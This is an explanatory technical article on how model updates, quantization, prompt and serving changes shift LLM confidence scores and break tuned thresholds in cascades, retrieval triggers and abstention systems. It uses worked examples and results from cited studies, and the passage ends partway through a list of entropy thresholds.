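# How model updates, quantization and prompt changes shift confidence scores and break tuned thresholds

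## What is a confidence threshold, and what is it tuned to?

A confidence threshold is a cut-off that determines what a system built on a language model does with the model's answer. The system gives each answer a confidence score, which is any number that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. If the score reaches the threshold, the system uses the answer. Otherwise, it calls a larger model, fetches documents, declines to answer or asks a person. Operators tune the threshold for a specific model, numerical precision and prompt (the text containing the instructions and the request). If any of these changes but the threshold stays the same, the threshold is stale, often with no error message or visible loss of accuracy.

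Together AI, which hosts models for customers, describes a typical case in its documentation. A cheap model sorts each incoming email into one of four categories. For most emails, its answer, such as "work", has a confidence score of about 0.99. This is above the application's threshold of 0.9, so the application accepts the answer and files the email. An ambiguous email often scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so the application sends it to a stronger model and uses that model's answer. This setup is called a cascade, and the escalation rate is the share of requests sent on to the stronger model or to a person.

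Cascades are common because they save money with little loss of quality. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks, using nine scores. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy. Adding a third or later model rarely helped.

The same rule can work as a retrieval trigger, which fetches documents when the score is low. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called FLARE that uses such a trigger. The model first drafts its next sentence without new documents. If the model gave any token (a word or piece of a word) in the draft a probability below a threshold θ, the system turns the draft into a search query, fetches documents, and has the model rewrite the sentence using them. At θ = 0 it never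 retrieves, and at θ = 1 it retrieves for every sentence. Jiang and colleagues picked θ separately for each dataset. They used the same model throughout but chose 0.8 for three datasets and 0.4 for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no commonsense questions. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once the system retrieved for more than half of the sentences, because needless documents added noise.

Later triggers still used a cut-off but applied it to different signals. According to *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), DRAGIN ignores common function words when it checks token probabilities, SeaKR uses the model's internal states, and Rowen compares answers across languages and models. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an analysis of 35 such methods in which simple uncertainty measures often matched complex pipelines. The most robust methods used entropy,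 a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, but they still needed a threshold calibrated for each domain.

A third use is abstention, in which the system answers if the score passes the threshold and otherwise declines. The answer rate is the share of questions it answers. *SCOPE* (2026) applies this rule to models that judge which of two answers is better, and accepts a verdict only when its uncertainty is at or below a cut-off. Many systems score uncertainty instead of confidence, so low scores pass rather than high ones.

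### Where the scores come from

At each step a language model computes one raw number, a logit, for every token it could output next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose only four tokens were possible, one for each email category. Logits of 6, 0, 0 and 0 give the first token a probability of 0.99, while logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give it 0.61. The probability of the token the model outputs is called the token probability. Programming interfaces usually return its logarithm, called the log probability or logprob. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows how to convert this back into a probability with the exponential function and accept a classification only when that probability is above a level such as 90%.

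An answer with many tokens has many probabilities, which the system must combine into one score. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to do this. Adding the log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which penalizes length. For example, five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77, while forty give 0.13. Averaging the log probabilities removes that penalty but can over-correct, so that the cascade escalates short answers too readily. Both methods can also hide one doubtful token, such as a name, among dozens of predictable ones. Taking the lowest token probability, as FLARE in effect does, exposes the doubtful token, but Gupta and colleagues found that no single quantile, including the lowest value, worked best on every dataset.

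*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's interface does not expose token probabilities and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. Burleigh, who works at the education platform Khan Academy, instead used stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence. The model judges whether a student's conversation meets a marking criterion, then writes a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its judgment is correct.

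Measuring agreement among repeated samples doesn't require access to probabilities either. In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) asked a model each multiple-choice question 16 times, with random variation in the output, and counted the answers. If option A comes up ten times, its score is 10/16, or 0.625. This method takes 16 calls instead of one, and the score can change only in steps of 1/16.

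### Calibration and ranking quality

A score can be good in two separate ways. The first is calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. They measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

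ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total.

The other property, ranking quality, is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose eight right answers all score 0.55 and two wrong answers all score 0.45. AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly as long as the scores don't shift. But the scores are very badly calibrated, because answers scored 0.55 are always right and answers scored 0.45 are always wrong, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.45. If all ten answers score 0.8 instead, ECE drops to 0 and AUROC to 0.5, and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A cascade therefore depends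 first on ranking quality. Calibration affects whether a score of 0.5 or 0.8 means the same thing in a new setting, and Burleigh expects a threshold on a well-calibrated score to be more likely to transfer.

### How operators choose the number

The most direct way to set a threshold is a sweep, which tries many values on a labelled check set of held-out examples with known answers. Burleigh had 2,100 marking decisions, each labelled by three experts, and tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. At each one, he replaced the small model's low-scoring decisions with those of a larger model from the same vendor. He then chose the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), within 0.02 of the large model's.

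| Small model | AUROC | ECE | Chosen threshold | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 0.77 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.073 | 0.80 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.097 | 0.99 | 13% |

The results differ widely even though the task, the labels and the question about confidence were identical. GPT-5.4 nano's confidence ratings are lower than its accuracy warrants, so a threshold close to Claude Haiku's escalates nearly half of its decisions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced only three distinct ratings, all near the top of the scale. No threshold met the 0.02 criterion for it, so Burleigh used the one with the highest agreement.

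An operator with a budget but no labeled data can choose a threshold to meet a target escalation rate. Gupta and colleagues give the average cost per request of a two-model cascade as c₁ + D × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the prices of the small and large models and D is the escalation rate. If the small model costs 1 and the large one 2.7, escalating 20% of requests costs 1.54 per request, or 43% less than always using the large model. To set the threshold, the operator needs only the distribution of scores across the system's requests, and picks the score below which 20% of them fall. This controls the average cost but not the error rate.

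In conformal methods, the operator first picks a tolerated miss rate α, such as 5%, and collects n labelled examples. Dou and colleagues score each example by how poorly its true answer fits the model's output, calculated as one minus the share of the model's sampled answers that match the true answer. The conformal threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With 500 examples and α = 5%, that is the 476th score. For a new question, the system keeps every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold. With α = 5%, this set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time, a property called coverage.

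The cascade accepts the small model's answer only if the set holds exactly one candidate. Suppose the 16 samples split into ten for A, four for B and one each for C and D. A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.75. At a threshold of 0.50, the set holds only A, so the cascade accepts it. At 0.80, the set also holds B, so the question goes to the larger model.

The coverage guarantee holds on average over requests and assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled examples and the new request are so alike in origin that their order carries no information. It does not limit the error rate among the answers the system keeps. If a system keeps 500 answers out of 1,000 requests and 50 of those are wrong, the wrong answers make up 5% of all requests but 10% of what users see. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) draws this distinction and lists newer methods that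 do control the error rate among kept answers. *SCOPE* proves such control for its judging rule, again under exchangeability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) borrows the procedure to tune acceptance thresholds on held-out data but does not claim conformal validity for them.

### A worked case: RouteNLP

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a business system with four tiers of models, from a small classifier to GPT-4 Turbo, and six tasks in finance, customer service and law. A separate router picks the starting tier for each request. The system then scores the answer's uncertainty as one minus the token probability, averaged over all tokens. If the score exceeds a threshold δ, the request moves up a tier.

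Every combination of task and tier has its own δ. To set it, Guo, Wu and Yiu run 500 labelled examples through the model and mark each answer as adequate or not against a standard for the task. They then set δ at the 95th percentile of the adequate answers' uncertainty scores. Their stated target is that inadequate answers the system keeps should make up at most 5% of requests.

The procedure does not ensure that target. Suppose 400 of the 500 answers are adequate and 100 are not. The threshold lands on the 381st adequate answer, so the system needlessly escalates the other 19. The 5% therefore limits needless escalations. How many of the 100 inadequate answers get through depends on their uncertainty scores, which were not used to set δ. If 80 of them lie above δ, the system keeps 20, or 4% of all requests. If their scores are distributed like those of the adequate answers, it keeps about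 95, or 19%.

The measured rate was 4.2% in tests (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.6%) and 4.8% in an eight-week pilot with about 5,000 requests a day and weekly recalibration. These results are respectable, but they depend on how well uncertainty separated good answers from bad ones on these tasks with these models. Using 5% in the formula does not guarantee similar results on another system.

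### What a tuned threshold takes as fixed

Each of these methods fits a number to scores that one particular setup produced. The setup has five parts.

- The model's weights, the learned numbers from which it computes its logits. New training changes them, and so does distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Guo, Wu and Yiu distil their cheaper tiers repeatedly and recalibrate every δ after each round. A vendor can also change the weights behind an unchanged name, unless the customer uses a pinned version, a name that the vendor says will keep pointing to the same model. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which covers a service that scores text and images for harmful content, warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.
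- The numerical precision of those weights. Quantization stores them with fewer bits to save memory and time, and the rounding carries through to the logits. The third tier of RouteNLP is a quantized copy of the model Mixtral-8×7B, so its δ belongs to that copy and not to the original.
- The prompt. Every token probability is conditional on all the text before it, including instructions, examples and output format. Stated confidence depends on wording as well, and Burleigh, who used a single phrasing, calls for tests of other phrasings before anyone deploys such a system.
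- The serving software, which runs the model's arithmetic and applies settings such as temperature, the degree of randomness in the choice of tokens. Dou and colleagues drew their 16 samples at a temperature of 0.7. At a higher setting the samples scatter more, and agreement falls even though the model is the same.
- The mix of requests. With an ordinary confidence threshold, Dou and colleagues point out, operators must repeat the sweep for every new pair of models, benchmark or spread of difficulty. A conformal threshold depends on the mix too, through exchangeability. When Guo, Wu and Yiu tested RouteNLP on requests from a different domain, the rate they had measured at 4.2% rose to 8.1%.

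## Why can a threshold fail while the model's accuracy stays the same?

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while a threshold depends on the probability the model gives that answer. An update can therefore change every score in a system without changing any of the answers. Suppose two models sort the same email, and one gives the category "work" a probability of 0.95 while the other gives it 0.55. Both file the email under "work", so their accuracy on it is the same. But a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the first model's answer and escalates the second's.

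The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two options, such as yes or no. The softmax formula then fixes the odds, which are the probability p of the chosen option divided by the probability of the other one:

p / (1 − p) = exp(z₁ − z₂)

Suppose an update doubles both logits in a two-class model. The difference between them also doubles, which squares the odds. An answer that used to score 2/3 had odds of 2 to 1. It now has odds of 4 to 1 and scores 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 now passes every answer that used to score above 2/3. The model's answers and accuracy stay the same because the larger logit is still larger.

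An unchanged threshold can let many more wrong answers through after an update. Suppose the old scores ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1 and were perfectly calibrated, so the model was right on 75% of questions. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepted 40% of the answers, and 10% of those were wrong. After an update that doubles the logits, it accepts 67%, and 17% of those are wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the number of wrong answers that reach users rises from 40 to 111. The escalation rate falls from 60% to 33%, which reduces spending on escalation. If the update halves the logits instead, only answers that used to score above 0.94 still pass, and the escalation rate rises to 88%.

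The same rule covers any number of options. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that multiplying all logits by a positive number β raises every probability to the power β and rescales the results to sum to one. Engineers use this method, called temperature scaling, to correct overconfident models. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted answer. A real update retrains the weights and does not multiply every logit by the same number, so the doubling is an idealized case. Still, it shows that even a perfect result on an accuracy test does not limit how far the scores have moved.

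### Stretched, bunched and reordered scores

Whether a new threshold can fix the problem depends on how the update affected the order of the scores. The table shows five answers to two-option questions before and after three imaginary updates. The answers never change, so accuracy is 60% in every column.

| Answer | Old score | Stretched | Bunched | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
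| B (right) | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| C (right) | 0.85 | 0.970 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| D (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| E (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With the old scores, a threshold of 0.8 accepts the three right answers and rejects both wrong ones. Doubling the logits stretches the scale and lifts D, a wrong answer, above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.94 excludes D again and restores every earlier decision. Moving the threshold works in this way after any change that keeps the scores in the same order. *proxymate* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because every right answer that outscored a wrong one still does. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) notes that if the system keeps answering the same share of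 questions after such a transformation, it accepts exactly the same ones.

Some real updates come close to this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example answers, and a later one, preference optimization, trains it to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. Between these two stages, accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions changed by only half a percentage point, but overconfidence, the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, rose by 0.093. After temperature scaling, AUROC differed between the stages by no more than 0.016, which suggests that average confidence had risen while the order of the scores stayed roughly the same.

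*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests a safety filter, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how harmful a prompt looks. The filter's threshold can fail in the same way as a confidence threshold, although its score measures harmfulness rather than confidence. Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the filter. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by just 0.0058. False alarms at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

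Most of the change in false alarms came from a change in the scale of the scores. In 57 of 63 combinations of update and model layer, Shire and Kim could account for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 using only the change in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. The change in the average alone was enough in 46. But a new threshold may not fully restore the filter's performance, even when AUROC is stable. In the worst comparison, a new threshold brought false alarms back to 1%, but the filter then caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so it can stay about the same when the ranking gets slightly worse near the threshold.

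With three or more classes, scaling the logits can by itself change how cases rank by top score. In an example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), a classifier gives image A probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. It gives image B a probability of 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the other three, so A has the higher top score. Doubling the logits raises A's top score to 0.54 but B's to 0.57, because none of B's other classes is close to its top one. The effect is usually small. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three image classifiers, calibration improved considerably, but the classifiers barely got closer to a perfect ranking.

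Bunched scores are a different problem, since a threshold can only accept all of them or none. Extreme stretching can cause bunching. If an update multiplies the logits of a two-option question by ten, an old score of 0.67 becomes 0.999 and an old score of 0.80 becomes 0.999999. Their order is unchanged, but a system that rounds to two decimals records both as 1.00. Grouping scores into a few bins has the same effect, and Rabanser and Papernot warn that the choice among tied cases is then effectively random. Burleigh ran into this limit with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gave three distinct ratings.

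*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) attributes this kind of bunching to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. According to the paper, this training removes almost all uncertainty from right and wrong answers alike. Mistral-7B answered 5,537 questions with a confidence of at least 0.95, but only 74.6% of those answers were right. Discarding the least certain fifth raised that to 77.7%, whereas a perfect ranking would have raised it to 93%. The paper concludes that a confidence threshold alone cannot separate true answers from false ones. That is slightly too strong, because the discarded answers were wrong more often than a random fifth would have been. Looking only at answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 also narrows the range of scores. Still, a threshold within that range does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

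Reordering is harder to notice. In the last column of the table, a threshold of 0.8 still accepts three answers out of five, but one of them is now wrong, and no other threshold recovers the old result. Accuracy also stays the same if an update corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others, even though the system then needs to catch a different set of errors.

Fine-tuning can make confidence scores better or worse at ranking answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports tests of six models on translation, question answering and mathematics before and after fine-tuning. The tests used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system discards those with the lowest scores. The ratio is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for a worse than random one. When the score was the average log probability of the tokens, the ratio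 changed by between −0.47 and +0.63. The extremes came from small, older models, some of which could hardly do the task before fine-tuning, so their earlier scores may have meant little. But the ratio also moved in both directions for newer models, falling by 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B and rising by 0.22 for Qwen 2.5 14B on the same mathematics problems.

One cause is that an output's score depends on its resemblance to the fine-tuning data as well as its quality, according to *Confident in a Confidence Score*. If this changes the order of the outputs, rescaling the scores cannot restore it, and *proxymate* recommends replacing the signal, for example by retraining the model or adding new features. If the new order is better than the old one, the old threshold may still be in the wrong place, but a new threshold can give better results than the system had before.

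### How much can a fixed threshold drift?

A simple bound limits how many cases can change sides when the threshold stays put. Let F(t) be the share of cases that score t or lower. For a threshold q, the change in that share satisfies

|F_new(q) − F_old(q)| ≤ maxₜ |F_new(t) − F_old(t)|

The right-hand side is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative score distributions. The inequality holds because the gap at a single threshold cannot exceed the largest gap across all thresholds.

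In the doubling example, the share of answers accepted at 0.8 rose from 40% to 67%, a change of 27 percentage points. At 0.9, it would have risen from 20% to 50%. That 30-point change is about the largest at any threshold, so the KS distance is about 0.30. At 0.5, nothing would have changed, because every answer passed both before and after. The KS distance is therefore the smallest upper limit that holds for every threshold, but the change at a particular threshold can be smaller. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) proves a closely related result, in which the KS distance limits how far coverage for one kind of input can differ from its target. With enough data, the largest gap over all error rates equals that distance.

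The bound applies to how many cases pass, not whether their answers are correct. In the table, the reordered column has the same five scores as the old column, but they are attached to different answers. The KS distance between the columns is therefore 0 and the escalation rate stays the same, but a wrong answer passes the threshold.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, apply the bound to conformal thresholds. There the scores are those of the true answers, so the share that falls within the threshold is the coverage. They also split the change into two parts by imagining the new model at work on the old requests:

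|F_new model, new requests(q) − F_old model, old requests(q)| ≤ |F_new model, old requests(q) − F_old model, old requests(q)| + |F_new model, new requests(q) − F_new model, old requests(q)|

The first term on the right is the part due to the model, with the requests held fixed. Its size depends on how far scores move and how many cases lie near the threshold. If no score moves by more than 0.05, only cases within 0.05 of the threshold can cross it. In the doubling example, the old scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.5, so at most 10% of cases could cross in each direction.

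The second term is the effect of the change in requests, with the new model held fixed. It cannot exceed the total variation distance between the old and new request mixes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 15% of the traffic switches to a new kind of request and the rest stays the same, the second term is at most 15 percentage points.

The two parts can also cancel. Suppose a new model cuts the escalation rate from 60% to 33%, and a harder mix of requests then raises it to 55%. The net change is only 5 points, but the threshold now accepts many answers that the operator meant to escalate.

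### Evidence from repeated fine-tuning

Shihab and colleagues measured how large these changes get in practice. They fine-tuned five models (Pythia 410M and 1.4B, Llama-3 1B and 8B, and Mistral 7B) on one task after another, in eight sequences. Seven sequences consisted of classification or multiple-choice tasks, including legal and medical questions, and the eighth moved on to writing code. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After each step, they tested the current model on the tasks it had already seen, using conformal thresholds fitted to an earlier version of the model with a target coverage of 90%.

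In the most extreme case, coverage on Llama-3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its starting value. Across the seven classification sequences and all five models, coverage fell by 20.6 points on average and accuracy by 5.4.

Methods that protect accuracy did not protect the thresholds. On a mixed sequence of tasks, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and its coverage by 33.1 points. Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into the training cut the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. None of the ten methods Shihab and colleagues tried reduced the coverage loss further.

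In one run, Pythia-1.4B learned six language tasks in turn. Across combinations of task and training step, the KS distance between the old and new scores explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, and accuracy change explained 18%.

Some of the correlation behind the 89% is built in, because a change in coverage is the gap between the two score distributions at the threshold, and the KS distance is the largest such gap. The 18% is more informative because the arithmetic doesn't require it to be low. In this run, someone who watched only accuracy would have missed most of the change in coverage. Both figures come from one model and one sequence, not from all five models.

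Some of the stable accuracy in that run also means little, because a model that is already guessing has hardly any accuracy to lose. After training on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the model's coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy there changed by only two points. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the model started at 30% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing among the three options. On two other tasks with two options each, it started at 39% and 49%. The Llama-3 8B result is better evidence for the gap between coverage and accuracy than the steepest single drop.

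Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more coverage because their probabilities are more extreme, so a small change in the weights moves the scores further. The evidence is mixed. Llama-3 8B lost more coverage than Llama-3 1B on the classification sequences (24.6 points against 17.6), but the smaller Pythia model lost more than the larger one (20.7 against 17.9).

They also argue that the stale threshold, not the model, causes the problem, because refitting each threshold on 200 held-out examples brought coverage back to within about two points of the target. But refitting could restore coverage even if the order of the scores had changed. A conformal threshold can always reach its target coverage by keeping more candidate answers, since a set that holds every option must contain the right one.

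Coverage also doesn't measure how often the system escalates. Suppose a conformal threshold keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2, and the system escalates whenever it keeps more than one, as in the cascade by Dou, Lian and Li. A question with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 goes to the larger model. If an update doubles the logits, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, so the system keeps only the first option and doesn't escalate. If the second option was right, the user gets a wrong answer, and coverage and the escalation rate both fall. But coverage can also fall because the model favors wrong options more often, while the number of escalations stays the same. A drop in coverage from 0.92 to 0.61 shows that the threshold no longer does what its operator set it to do, but not how many more or fewer requests the system would escalate.

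## What does a stale threshold do to an escalation or retrieval pipeline?

A stale threshold changes which requests a system escalates, and therefore its accuracy and costs. In an invented example, a cascade receives 10,000 requests, of which the cheap model alone would answer 8,000 correctly. At the tuned threshold, the cascade keeps 7,000 of the cheap model's answers, 6,500 of them correct, and escalates the other 3,000 requests. The large model is right on 90% of whatever it receives, so it adds 2,700 correct answers, for an overall accuracy of 92%. If a call to the cheap model costs 1 unit and a call to the large one costs 10, the average cost per request is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units.

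Then an update raises the cheap model's scores without changing its answers, for example by doubling the logits, which squares the odds. Only 1,000 requests now fall below the threshold. The cascade keeps 2,000 of the cheap model's answers that it used to replace, and only 1,100 of those are right, whereas the large model would have got 1,800 right. The system's accuracy drops to 85% and its average cost halves, while the cheap model's accuracy stays at 80%.

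An update that lowers the scores has the opposite effect. Suppose 6,000 requests now escalate, and the cheap model is right on 3,900 of the 4,000 it keeps. The system's accuracy rises to 93%, but the average cost goes up to 7 units.

| | Tuned threshold | Scores rise | Scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests escalated | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Right answers from the cheap model | 6,500 of 7,000 | 7,600 of 9,000 | 3,900 of 4,000 |
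| Right answers from the large model | 2,700 | 900 | 5,400 |
| System accuracy | 92% | 85% | 93% |
| Cheap model's own accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average cost per request | 4 | 2 | 7 |

In both cases, the change in accuracy depends only on the requests that switch models:

change in accuracy = share of requests that switch × (accuracy of their new model − accuracy of their old model)

When scores rise, 20% of requests switch to the cheap model, which gets 55% of them right instead of 90%, so the system loses 0.2 × 35 = 7 points. When scores fall, another 30% of requests are escalated, but the system gains just 1 point because the cheap model was already right on 87% of them. The first 3,000 escalations added 1,200 right answers at 25 units each, while the next 3,000 added only 100, at 300 units each. Escalating everything would lower accuracy to 90%, because the cheap model is right on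 93% of the requests that the tuned system doesn't escalate.

### Too few and too many retrievals

If confidence scores rise and the threshold stays the same, a retrieval pipeline fetches documents too rarely, and answers that a document would have corrected stay wrong. If scores fall, it fetches too often. Each needless fetch adds delay and puts irrelevant text into the prompt, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

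In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) measured what happens when only the scale of the scores changes. Three models answered questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that require combining several facts. Each model gave an answer and a stated confidence before seeing any documents and again after each of three batches of passages. Chhikara saved these answers and scores, then applied the same rule to them twice. The rule accepts an answer once its confidence reaches 0.7 and otherwise fetches the next batch. If the confidence is still too low after the third batch, the system declines to answer or escalates.

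The first run used the models' own ratings, and the second used those ratings after isotonic regression, which rescales scores to fit observed accuracy and keeps their order, though it can create ties. The models were overconfident, so the rescaling mostly lowered their ratings. For Mistral Small 4, the average number of fetches per question rose from 0.12 to 2.56, but the share of all questions it answered correctly stayed at 35.7%. The extra documents improved its answers, but the system accepted an answer to only 43.8% of questions, down from 99.9%. If the system had always fetched all three batches and then answered, it would have got 76.1% of questions right.

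The other two models gained more from their extra fetches. Qwen3-235B gained 10.7 percentage points with about one more fetch per question, and GPT-OSS-120B gained 2.0 points with 1.1 more. But on MuSiQue, the harder dataset, all three models lost between 2.9 and 16.7 points. These losses partly reflect the scoring, which counts every declined or escalated question as a failure. In a real system, a person or a stronger model might answer some of those questions.

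The same experiment in reverse shows how a stale threshold can cause too few fetches. Suppose an operator has tuned the threshold of 0.7 to the rescaled ratings, and a software change then removes the rescaling step. With Mistral, fetches would fall from 2.56 to 0.12 per question, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 18% to 64%.

Across the three models, one more batch of passages corrected a wrong answer in 17.7% of cases and made a right one wrong in 3.6%. A live search engine would probably help less, because Chhikara built the batches partly from passages that the datasets mark as supporting the answer. Chhikara also points out that confidence estimates whether the current answer is right, whereas the decision to retrieve depends on whether the next document will improve it. Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't predict that improvement.

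A retrieval threshold can also go stale in the middle of a single request, because each fetched document changes the prompt. Chhikara fitted a rescaling of the models' confidence ratings to answers given without documents. On new questions without documents, it cut Mistral's ECE from 0.442 to 0.025. After Mistral had received three batches of passages, the rescaled ratings had an ECE of 0.230, worse than the original ratings' 0.154. The same reversal occurred for the other two models.

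### Thresholds carried from one model to another

In *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026), the same retrieval threshold would fetch documents far more often for two commercial models than for a third. Each model gave provisional answers to 3,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. A threshold of 1.0, which fetches documents unless the model claims complete certainty, would trigger retrieval on 99.2% of questions with GPT-5.5, 99.9% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 62.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

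On held-out data, a threshold of 1.0 worked best for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but 0.9 worked best for Claude. An operator who moved from Gemini to Claude and kept the threshold at 1.0 would fetch documents for nearly every question, instead of for 75.9% of them, as at 0.9. Operators could not have predicted these differences from average confidence, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini had similar averages (0.85 and 0.88), but Gemini gave a rating of exactly 1 far more often.

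In Sah and colleagues' results, retrieving too rarely did more harm than retrieving needlessly. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system with the tuned threshold retrieved documents for only 45% of Gemini's questions. Its answers scored 0.368, a statistically significant drop from the 0.415 it scored when it always retrieved. Always retrieving scored lower than never retrieving in three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.007 to 0.025, and none of these drops was significant.

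Getting the confidence rating takes an extra call to the model. Across all three models, the system that used this rating to trigger retrieval used 28% more tokens than one that always retrieved. If a stale threshold triggers retrieval on almost every question, the operator pays for both the extra calls and the needless retrievals.

Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, give the clearest measurement of a carried-over threshold. The assistant they studied listens to a conversation and occasionally offers the user a hint of one to three words. At each pause, a small model called a gate scores how likely the user is to need a hint, and if the score reaches a threshold, a generator writes one. The score measures the need for help rather than the correctness of an answer, but the threshold controls calls to another model, as in a cascade. About 12% of the 28,058 test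 pauses called for a hint.

Talukder and Haque chose the threshold for each gate that gave the highest F1 on separate validation data. F1 combines the share of needed hints that the gate catches with the share of its alarms that are right. They also found the threshold at which each gate raises a false alarm at 2% of the pauses that need no hint. The table shows the five gates built on decoders, models that generate text one token at a time.

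| Gate model | Best threshold | F1 at that threshold | Threshold for 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.62 | 0.780 | 0.725 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.24 | 0.760 | 0.355 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.13 | 0.721 | 0.205 |

In the worst swap, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 points of F1 (on a 100-point scale) when it ran at another model's threshold. This gate already misses 45% of the needed hints at a threshold of 0.205, and it would stay silent even more often near 0.6. The reverse swap would cause too many interruptions. At its own best threshold, Llama-3.2-1B raises a false alarm at 3.5% of the pauses that need no hint. That rate rises to 10% at 0.36 and would be higher still at Gemma-3-270M's threshold of 0.13.

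These problems are hard to detect from accuracy alone. Gemma-3-1B's F1 is only four points below Llama's, but its best threshold is less than half as high. An operator who swapped Llama for Qwen or SmolLM2 would have found that the old threshold still worked, and might then have trusted it with Gemma. However, these swaps are between model families, a bigger change than most updates. A language model also produced both the dialogues and the labels marking where a hint was needed.

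Thresholds on entropy vary between models too. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that adds up the entropy of a model's first 64 tokens and uses the result to decide how the model should answer. If entropy is rising and the total exceeds a threshold, the system asks for a bare answer with no explanation. A separate search for each model gave these thresholds:

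- 10 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507
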